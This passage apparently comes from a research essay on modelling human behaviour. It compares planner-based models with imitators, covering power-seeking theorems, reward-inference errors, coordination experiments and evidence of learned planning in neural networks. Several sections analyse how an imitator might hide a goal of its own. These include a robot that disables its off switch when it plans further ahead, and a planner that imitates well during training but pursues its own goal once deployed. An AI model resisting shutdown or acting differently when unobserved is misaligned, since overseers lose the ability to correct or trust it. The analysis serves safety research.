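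Other studies found similar results. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people gave up money to make their own decisions rather than delegate them, and that overconfidence didn't fully explain this. *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice* describes research in which people preferred options that led to further choices, even though the further choices didn't affect the outcome.

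An accurate model of people should therefore include some preference for keeping options open. Trajectory noise adds such a preference, but its strength depends on β and the number of possible trajectories, when it should depend on how much people value control.

### Predicting power-seeking and seeking power

The retargetability theorem is about how many goals favour an option, but a fitted model of a person usually has only one goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes results of this kind as general tendencies, "not facts about any fixed agent". If Pac-Man's goal is the one in the first row of the table, he goes to the ghost with probability 0.993 at β = 1, and the four goals that favour fruit don't affect that probability.

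Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most permutations of his values would favour a crime. But having more crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and moral learning didn't assign his values at random.

Counting permutations of goals matters more when a modeller knows nothing about a person's goal. If all six Pac-Man goals are equally probable, the average probability of survival is two-thirds at any β. Equal probability is a poor starting assumption about people, though, because they rarely want to meet the ghost. A model can also infer the wrong goal from a person's behaviour. These errors may not be random, so counting permutations doesn't show how likely they are to favour power.

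Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build a machine that seeks power over the world. The results are not worrying, for instance, if the machine's goals match human interests. But they expect the tendency to become more important as training methods improve, because better methods can direct a machine towards a wider range of outcomes.

People also seek money, influence and freedom of action, and a good model should predict this. As Thorstad points out, wanting a monthly salary is very different from being willing to rob a bank, and very few people want to rule the world. A model that predicts that somebody will save for a house or run for mayor may be right, and making the prediction does not give the machine any wealth or influence. Whether a planning subroutine could seek power for itself while making such predictions is a separate question.

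The distinction matters less when a machine does what the model predicts, because any preference for options in the model then affects the machine's behaviour. A good imitator gets this preference from recordings of people, so it will keep its options open about as often as they did. Trajectory noise can produce a far stronger preference, as with the robot that would give up as much as 11 points to stay on. With noise on single actions, even a small advantage to switching off would make that the more likely choice.

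## What happens when the model has the goal or the person's reasoning wrong?

The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because people had written down the wrong goal, which is risk 1. A planner-based model of a person usually infers the goal from the person's behaviour instead. But the inferred goal can be wrong too, and the planner will then search for the best way to reach it, just as it would for the right one.

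### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose the walker takes route A to the office every morning, although route B is faster. The walker may want to get there quickly but be bad at choosing routes, or may be good at choosing routes and like the river along route A. Both explanations fit every recorded morning, so recording more mornings won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. Here "planner" has a looser meaning than usual: any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, however badly. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, which gives one action for each state. Their first theorem is:

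For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone never rules out any goal, because it could always come from a planner p that ignores the reward function and returns the person's policy π. A machine designed to help the person therefore can't guarantee a small loss. Whatever it does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss, compared with the best policy for that goal, at least half of the largest possible loss.

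Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't get around this theorem by preferring simple explanations, although that usually works for theorems of this kind. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. Another is that the person earns a point for doing whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always plans for the reverse of what they want.

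They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of "sensible".

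The theorem allows any planner, so inferring a person's goal requires an assumption about how people plan or what they want. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, which excludes a person who plans for the reverse of their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can supply them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. Inference is therefore possible, but its result depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked against the data.

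Getting the goal or the reasoning wrong doesn't affect forecasts of behaviour that the observer already knows. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls two sets of preferences "prediction-identical" if no data can tell them apart. Both explanations of the walker's behaviour predict route A tomorrow. The difference matters when a machine acts for the walker, because it should look for a faster route under one explanation and a route with more river under the other.

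### A short-sighted person

Modellers usually assume Boltzmann rationality and use that assumption to infer the person's goal. If the person decides in some other way, the model is *misspecified*. *Human irrationality* uses simulated people to measure how much this worsens the inference, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer.

One of its tests uses a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4 points. Falling into a hole loses 10 points, and one move in five slips sideways. The simulated person looks at most four moves ahead. Only the bottom reward is within four moves of the start, so the person heads for it even if the top reward is worth much more. A Boltzmann-rational person would head for the bottom reward only if the top one were not worth much more.

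In a simplified version without slips, suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1, and an observer considers these values and the reverse equally likely. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person would go to the bottom with a probability of about 0.05 under the true values and 0.95 under the reversed ones. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore gives the reversed goal a probability of 0.95 after seeing one walk to the bottom. After three walks, the probability is above 0.999, so the observer is further from the truth than before seeing any data. An observer who knew that the person was short-sighted would stay at 0.5, since such a person goes to the bottom in both cases.

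In the larger tests, too, treating a systematic bias as noise gave much worse inferences than modelling the bias correctly, and sometimes worse ones than keeping the prior. But an approximate model of the bias often gave better inferences than the Boltzmann-rational model, which treats it as noise. This was true of models with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and of a model that gave rewards less weight the later they came, when the person in fact ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

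A bias can even make a goal easier to infer. In a simulated merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions tested, so watching the driver revealed almost nothing about which one applied. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed. Watching this driver revealed about half of the information needed to identify the reward function, provided that the observer's model included the short-sightedness.

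### Closed cafés and unseen peanuts

A model can also misinterpret a sensible plan if it is wrong about what the person knows. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew this can't explain the trip as an attempt to get coffee, so it may conclude that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine somebody who keeps forgetting passwords. A model might infer from this person's keystrokes that they want to reset their passwords.

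In their worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A standard model treats her as rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort of doing it. When she finishes, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to about where it began. A second model, which allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

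A model can predict behaviour accurately and still contain these mistakes. Suppose somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99% of days. A model with the real goal but small errors in the plan may score lower. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong goal.

False beliefs about how the world works have a similar effect. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats people's mistakes as good plans for an imagined world, such as one with less inertia. In simulations, a standard method that assumed correct beliefs inferred the wrong rewards. The method worked once the researchers had estimated the beliefs separately from tasks with known goals. The known goals were essential because they removed one of the two unknowns in Armstrong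 and Mindermann's problem.

The model can also be wrong about which options the person is choosing between, as it was for the couple sharing a burrito. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A model that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

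The experiments tested different errors in simulated grids with patches of lava, where the model observed one route and then planned its own. The table shows the average reward lost because the model had the wrong list of options. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

| The model's list | Best option on both lists | Best option only on the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | – |
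| Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

Most errors did little harm, and the median loss was zero in every case. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. In one of these, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and took the one with slightly less. The model's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person had rejected. The chosen route was the worst on the list, so the model inferred that the person liked lava and long walks. This is much worse than an imprecise estimate of what the person likes, because a better planner using it would find routes with even more lava.

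### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the goal?

All models of people are somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the inferred goal can still be far from the true one. For any model, any recordings and any task with a continuous range of actions, the paper constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state and for every goal. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two goals under consideration.

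In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. One goal favours small numbers and another favours large ones. The person has the first goal, but also has a quirk that very strongly draws them to numbers extremely close to 1. If the only recording shows the person picking 1, the model infers the second goal. Because the quirk affects such a narrow range, it hardly changes the person's behaviour overall, and the person would rarely pick a number in that range. An observer would therefore have to be very unlucky to record only such choices.

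Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. Their main one is *strong log-concavity*: as the goal moves away from the value that best explains an action, the logarithm of the action's probability must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. They also assume that the recordings would identify the goal if the model were right, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Then

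average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × KL(person‖model)

with the divergence averaged over the situations that the person gets into. The reason is fairly simple. The inferred goal is the one that makes the recordings most probable under the model, so it must fit them at least as well as the true goal does. How much better it can fit is limited by the KL divergence. If the fit falls off like a parabola, the true goal can't be far away.

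The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the goal parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound is also sometimes too loose to be informative. One version limits the divergence for a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.9 for the person, that limit is 1,200 nats. Even a model that gave each of the person's actions a probability of one in a million would have a divergence of at most about 14 nats.

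Their experiments are more encouraging. In several simulated tasks, errors in the inferred goal shrank as the model improved. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained an imitator on the recordings. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. As the researchers mixed more of this imitator into a near-optimal model, the model's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. But mixing in the right answer improves a model gradually, and real improvements may be less steady.

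### The right goal in a new place

Even a model that has a person's goal right may not be able to predict what they will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can conclude from an agent's past behaviour about how it will act in a new setting. They study AI agents, but their assumptions are similar to those of a planner-based model without noise. They assume that the agent has beliefs about how the world works and takes the action with the best expected result. They also assume that, in the old setting, the agent's beliefs about what its actions do are correct, and the observer sees both the actions and how good the results were.

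In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients, 40% of whom have a particular blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of this group, and treatment 0 works for half. The AI must then choose a treatment for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure.

The observer can't tell which treatment the AI prefers. The old data show what the treatments do for people who have this level naturally, but not what they would do for the other 60% on the second drug. The AI may expect treatment 1 to fail for all of those people and treatment 0 to work for all of them. It then rates treatment 1 at 0.4 and treatment 0 at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it expects the reverse, the ratings are 1.0 and 0.2. Its preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference between the two ratings, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and every value in that range fits what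 the observer has seen.

Bellot and colleagues prove that when a change fixes something at a known value, as this one does, an observer can rule out an action if and only if some alternative is better under every set of beliefs that fits the data. With the success rates above, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. If the agent learns that part of the world has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

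Watching the agent in several settings and knowing about cause and effect both narrow the range, while doubt about the goal widens it. For example, if the AI pursues its own idea of health, and that idea agrees with at least 90% of the good results the observer records, the lower limit on its preference for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

These are limits on certainty. An observer who makes reasonable guesses about people's beliefs may often be right, but has to base those guesses on something other than the recorded behaviour.

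### One error, three uses

The harm from a wrong inference depends on how people use the prediction. Suppose somebody only reads a forecast of what the peanut shopper will buy. The forecast will be right as long as the shop stays the same, because the shopper will keep buying the flashy packet. If the shop moves the cheap packet to eye level, the forecast will be wrong, and the reader can see that it was.

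A machine that uses the same model to shop for the shopper does more damage. It looks for flashy packaging, high prices and small portions. It can compare every packet in every shop, so it can find a worse purchase than the shopper ever made.

Now suppose the shop uses the model to set its price. The shop has only ever charged £3, and the model has inferred that the shopper likes paying more. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

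| Price | Forecast chance of a sale | Real chance | Forecast takings | Real takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | £2.70 | £2.70 |
| £4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | £3.68 | £2.00 |
| £5 | 0.94 | 0.10 | £4.70 | £0.50 |

The forecast is perfect at the only price anyone has tested. The planner chooses £5, where the forecast is most wrong, because the error makes that price look good. Random errors would cause a similar problem. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 actions, the figure rises to about 3.2. So a planner that considers more actions tends to choose one with a larger error.

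### Partners who weren't perfect

The cooking game Overcooked provides a real case of the third use. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) begins with two small games to explain why the wrong model of a person matters more in cooperation than in competition. In both, the AI expects the human to play perfectly, and the human makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the AI picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and the mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the move that could earn them both 8, and the mistake leaves them with 1, the worst possible result. A planner that expects perfect play is safe when an opponent plays worse than that, but not when a partner does.

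They then trained artificial players for five kitchens. Some learned by playing with copies of themselves, and others within a small population of artificial players. Both kinds learned to play as if their partner would act like them. A third kind learned by playing with a behaviour-cloned model of a person. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and trained this model on roughly half of them. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens, with the same kind of partner throughout.

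The players trained with the imitator earned more than the self-trained and population-trained players in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of those two groups in the other two. Overall, their advantage was statistically significant over both the self-trained players (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, they and their human partners also did better than two people playing together.

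The researchers had removed 41 games from this analysis, many of them because the person seemed to be testing the AI's limits instead of trying to cooperate. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over the self-trained players narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People also adapted to their partners, for instance by learning to stay out of the way, which probably reduced the gap. The gap was larger in simulations where a second imitator replaced the person.

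In one kitchen, the self-trained player used only the top pot and waited for its partner to deliver soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom pot. In another, players that expected everyone to circulate in one direction kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also tested an explicit planner in two of the kitchens. It worked out the best joint plan for both players, took the first step, and planned again based on what its partner did. It did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with the simulated person. Much of the drop seems to have come from the assumption that the partner would move as efficiently as possible. Planning again at every step didn't fix this, because each new plan relied on the same assumption.

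*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* reports that a planner did well when it had the exact model of the simulated person it played with. When it instead had a slightly different imitator, trained on other recordings from the same kitchen, it could do even worse than a planner built for a perfect partner. An appendix explains that the two players often got stuck in a loop until the game ended, partly because both were set to always take their most likely action to make planning easier. A little randomness might have broken the loops.

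It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from modelling people. An imitator is less predictable than a trained player, so practising with one may help just by providing variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, since training within a population should also provide variety and didn't help. But the later paper *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a player on a deliberately diverse set of ways to cooperate. In one kitchen, with 25 human participants, that player earned a higher average score than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). Enough variety may therefore provide some of the same benefit as an accurate model.

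Training a player with partners who cooperate in different ways doesn't prepare it for partners who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player trained with varied partners who all tried to maximize the game's score. When its human partner wanted to make tomato soup, the player added onions anyway. The mixed soups were worth nothing, so the result was worse than having no help. This player was wrong about the person's goal, whereas Carroll and colleagues' players had the right goal but were wrong about how people pursue it.

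### How imitators go wrong

An imitator doesn't infer a goal, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't affect it. All the goals that fit a person's policy lead to that same policy, which is all an imitator has to learn. It doesn't need to understand biases either. An imitator trained on the short-sighted person would walk to the bottom reward, as that person does, without concluding anything about the top one.

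This advantage holds only in situations the recordings cover. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues apply to any method that relies only on past behaviour, so neither an imitator's predictions nor a planner-based model's are guaranteed in a new setting. Steinhardt and Evans add that both kinds of model have to recognize actions before learning from them, which is hard when the action is a nod in a video of two pilots. They also note that an imitator may have trouble using recordings from a different task, such as driving in the 1930s. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the errors an imitator makes outside its data, just as the shop's planner exploited the error about prices.

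Planner-based models and imitators tend to fail differently. Carroll and colleagues' imitators sometimes repeated one action forever, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. A planner-based model with the wrong goal, such as buying the most expensive peanuts, doesn't get stuck like this and pursues that goal efficiently even in a new shop. An imitator of the same shopper would probably buy the usual packet in the usual shop, but might do almost anything in a new one.

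Aimless behaviour is usually easier to notice than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and it is less likely to get worse as the machine gains more options. It isn't always safer, though, because an imitator that freezes while driving on a motorway could kill someone.

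## Could planning inside a predictor pursue ends of its own?

An imitator has no written goal that could be wrong, but training could still produce a goal. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match recordings of people, and since people plan, a network that plans may match them best. The planning might then serve an end that nobody chose, which is risk 4.

### From copying people to planning

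Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should closely approximate the process behind them. That process involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may carry out a planning process that differs from the person's, probably has instrumental goals, and is dangerous.

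In his example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or care about something only up to a point, and the model might learn the planning without the limit. This could change what the robot with the off switch does. Suppose that disabling the switch loses the robot 2 points once and gains it an average of 0.1 points on every later day. If it plans ten days ahead, it expects to gain only 1 point, which is less than the 2 it would lose, so it leaves the switch alone. If it has the same goal but plans 1,000 days ahead, it expects to gain 100 points, so it disables the switch.

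Krueger was very uncertain how serious the problem is. He pointed out that an approximate copy may be close enough for its mistakes to do little harm, and that designers could choose a type of model that can't represent planning. A person may also have information that the imitator lacks, in which case the best imitation might look quite unlike the person's own reasoning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes a related argument that applies even if the copy is perfect. Cohen and Hutter quote a 2023 post in which he points out that if you can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (planning), "somewhere inside you is the ability" to do those things. They add that this would be dangerous if the planning subroutine discovered that controlling people was the best way to achieve its ends, and then controlled them.

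Yudkowsky's point is hard to deny: a program that reliably predicts what an accountant will write at the bottom of a new column of figures must be able to add. But a program can be able to plan without having a goal, and most of the dispute is about whether the ability to plan leads to having goals.

### Do trained networks plan?

Reading a future action from a network's internal activity isn't enough to show that the network plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6. Its later outputs are predictable, but counting in twos requires no plan. Better evidence comes from changing the internal activity and checking whether the later behaviour changes to match.

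The Sokoban network from earlier passes this test. It learned to push four boxes onto four targets through reward over 250 million steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* showed that simple classifiers called probes could predict from the network's activity whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activity to represent the long one. When they altered the last of the network's three layers, it walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random alterations of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps first, as expected of a search given more time.

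The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, is a case closer to imitation. It can propose a move without any search program around it. It learns from games that Leela plays against itself, by matching the moves that a tree search preferred, so it imitates a search rather than a person. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that it had learned to look ahead. In positions where it finds a single best line, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.

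Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and found that its learned expectations can override its look-ahead. So a network can contain a planning process that doesn't determine the network's behaviour.

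Language models are the most important case because they begin as imitators of people. They first learn to predict the next word of human text, which is behaviour cloning on a huge scale. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train base models further, often using rewards, to follow instructions and solve problems.

Researchers often use rhyming couplets to test whether language models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to write the second line. A model that improvises writes one word at a time and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end. A model that plans chooses the rhyme in advance and writes a line that leads up to it.

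The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained further after learning to predict text. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" was present before the model began that line, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "powerful habit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different word into the model's activity made the line end with that word 70% of the time. It also reports that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.

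If predicting text is enough to produce planning, base models should plan too. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models paired with their instruction-tuned versions. They took second lines that each model had written for rhyming couplets, deleted the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line, so nothing indicated that the line came from a rhyme. All 23 models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have led towards it. The evidence of planning was generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning.

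Other studies found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models by altering the activity that represents the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme fit it no better than the words of the original line did. The models mostly stored the rhyme and used it near the end of the line.

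Jacopin's own experiments used four small base models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. One experiment replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models of different families and sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, but not different types of training. In the larger models, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But replacing that activity redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with.

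These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme in every model by altering its activity at the last word of the first line, but this doesn't show planning, because a model that improvises has to use that word too. Their fill-in test is better evidence and suggests that even base models prepare for a rhyme to some extent. The other experiments suggest that in most of these models the preparation is slight, or starts late in the line.

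Plans that cover only a word or two are easier to find. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Activity representing "accountant" was already present when the model chose the article, and suppressing it made "an" less likely. The base versions of these models did slightly better at this task than the instruction-tuned ones, but much worse at choosing "is" before a number they had to calculate. The researchers attribute the second difference to the mathematics in instruction tuning. So training on prediction alone can produce a short plan, at least for common phrases.

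Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why training on text prediction doesn't produce longer plans. During this training, the recorded text supplies every earlier word. If the model doesn't plan for "accountant" and so fails to predict the "an" before it, the text supplies "an" anyway and the model predicts the next word from there, so it never has to deal with the results of its own poor planning. A model trained by reward on its own outputs does, so its training encourages planning more. In behaviour cloning of any kind, as in text prediction, the recording supplies the earlier steps.

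The evidence therefore partly supports the start of Krueger's argument. Networks can learn to plan without anyone programming them to, and Leela's network learned to plan by copying a planner's choices. But the clearest and longest plans are in networks that learned by reward or copied a powerful search, while the purest imitators of people show plans of a few words. The language models in these experiments were also much smaller than today's leading models, which probably plan further ahead. Those leading models are poor evidence about imitation, though, because, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out, they were also trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from a purely predictive model.

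### Does training remove superhuman planning?

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if imitators plan, they would plan only in ways that people do. Nobody has gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Training that rewards close imitation should push a network away from such behaviour.

They read Krueger as arguing that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner biased towards simple explanations may learn the optimal version. They answer that learning algorithms select explanations by how well they fit the data, and optimal planning fits human behaviour badly. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over a paper's wording, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

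A rough calculation shows how quickly data can outweigh a preference for simplicity. Suppose that an unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than a human-like one, and that the learner starts out favouring it by 2^100 to 1. In the Minecraft experiments, the imitator typically gave a builder's real action about 140 times the probability that AlphaZero did. If the unlimited planner predicts people as badly as AlphaZero did, each recorded action divides the odds in its favour by about 140, and after 15 actions the learner favours the human-like planner.

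This works only where the two explanations make different predictions. If all the recordings show tasks that take a day, a planner that looks ten days ahead may act just like one that looks 1,000 days ahead, and more recordings of the same kind won't show which one is right. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, in which every recorded action in some context is optimal. They reply that the learner has to explain the whole dataset, and that "act like a person, except in these contexts, where you should plan optimally" is a cumbersome explanation. People also couldn't limit the dataset to optimal actions, because they can't tell which actions are optimal.

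They also consider the possibility that the human-like planner and the unlimited planner may be such similar programs that a network learns the unlimited one by accident. They answer that if a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

These replies are convincing about a planner that would try to seize control whenever it could, because it would wrongly predict almost any recording of somebody at work. They are less convincing about a planner that looks a little further ahead than people do, or has a slightly wrong goal. Its errors on the recordings would be small and rare, so training would only weakly correct them. And no recording shows what a person would do with far more power than anyone has ever had, the situation in which a missing limit would matter most.

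Krueger considers the argument from data a very good one, but he isn't sure that it settles the matter for neural networks, which don't weigh all possible explanations at once. He pictures them learning through a series of sudden insights while also memorizing exceptions. A network might first discover that planning explains a lot of what people do, and only later add the limits, shortcuts and restrictions that make the planning human. In between, the network would pass through a dangerous stage in which it plans, but not yet like a person.

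The experiments on learned planning give this idea mixed support. In the Sokoban network, the ability to improve a plan with extra time appeared early in training. But that network learned by reward, so it had no human limits to acquire later. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that language models, contrary to Krueger's account, begin to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their errors, and that they learn to plan separately for each kind of task. The Qwen-3 models could choose "an" because they anticipated "accountant", but they hardly planned their couplets. A network that learns planning piece by piece might never go through a stage of general, unlimited planning. This is only a hypothesis, based on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

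The danger of the stage would also depend on what happens to the network's outputs during training. In ordinary behaviour cloning, the training program discards the outputs after comparing them with the recordings, so a bad plan would do harm only if someone stopped training too early and used the network. With DAgger, a method in which the machine acts and an expert corrects it, the machine carries out its choices while it is still learning.

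### Where would the goal come from?

Christiano distinguishes two ways an imitator could contain an optimizer. In the first, the network plans because it copies people, who plan. In the second, something inside the network has a goal, and it works out what a person would do because a correct answer serves that goal. He expects most real systems to be a messy mixture of the two, but the difference matters because only the first kind of optimizer gets its goal and its limits from people.

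Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky is about planning that results from imitation. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions, and a model of what those actions do. To simulate a person, it is given that person's goal, actions, and model. For example, to predict the walker from earlier, the subroutine would need the goal of reaching the office, the possible turns at each corner, and a map. It might output "turn left", but that wouldn't make anything in the computer turn left.

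Another example seems more worrying at first. A subroutine works out how somebody could get computers manufactured by typing emails and using a bank account, and it outputs the required keystrokes. But no computers get made unless something sends those emails and accesses that account. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the subroutine exists, but it doesn't show that anything would carry out its plans.

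Cohen and Hutter describe one exception. The computer has to store the subroutine's output in memory, so producing an output has a physical effect. If the available actions consisted of writing values to those memory locations, producing the plan would also carry it out. But a person couldn't have made such a plan, so there is no reason to give those actions to a subroutine that simulates people.

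This reply depends on the subroutine getting the right inputs, which is hard to check in a learned network. An imitator could learn the wrong goal for a person, as the agent in the coin game did for its own task. It would then describe a plan for something the person doesn't want, but it still wouldn't pursue that plan itself.

The planning a predictor does to produce its imitation needs a different reply, because its goal isn't a person's. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a really good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to and which thoughts to think. These decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately, which, like most goals, would be easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources.

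Cohen and Hutter argue that the part of the network making these decisions would have no basis for connecting them with the outside world. Its choices have so far affected only the computation that produces the prediction, so a model of effects limited to that computation explains everything it has experienced. Including effects on the rest of the planet would require extra rules for how its choices cause them, and no experience supports such rules. Even extensive knowledge of the planet doesn't supply them, because a planner has to evaluate actions it never takes. A hardware fault could in principle let the computation affect the outside world, but this would have to happen by accident before anything could learn to exploit it.

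The most troubling version comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In it, a planner inside the network understands that training will change it if it predicts badly, so it imitates people well during training and pursues its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and they make two objections to applying the idea to imitators. One is that the planner would have to believe in a future beyond the next training update, and nothing in imitation training makes that belief useful.

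The other argument is that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to pass that part's answer along. A fixed connection could do the same, so training should gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

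Christiano thinks that the language models he has seen optimize mostly as a result of imitating. The easiest way to get such a model to solve a hard problem is to have it imitate a person solving one. If its imitation came from a strong optimizer, setting up a situation in which the model has to solve the problem to predict what somebody will do should work just as well, but getting a solution this way is much harder.

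It is unclear whether or when a network would switch from directly copying human thinking to using a general reasoner that works out how people think from facts about the world, such as how they evolved. Human brains are extremely complicated, so the reasoner might be simpler than a direct copy. But it would need a lot of computation for every prediction, and a network has only a limited amount. Nobody has proposed a concrete sign that the switch is near.

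### Planners that people write in

A planner-based model contains a planning subroutine by design, whereas an imitator might learn one in training. The table shows how the two subroutines differ.

| | Written in by a modeller | Learned by an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A reward function that people can read | Unlabelled, somewhere in the network |
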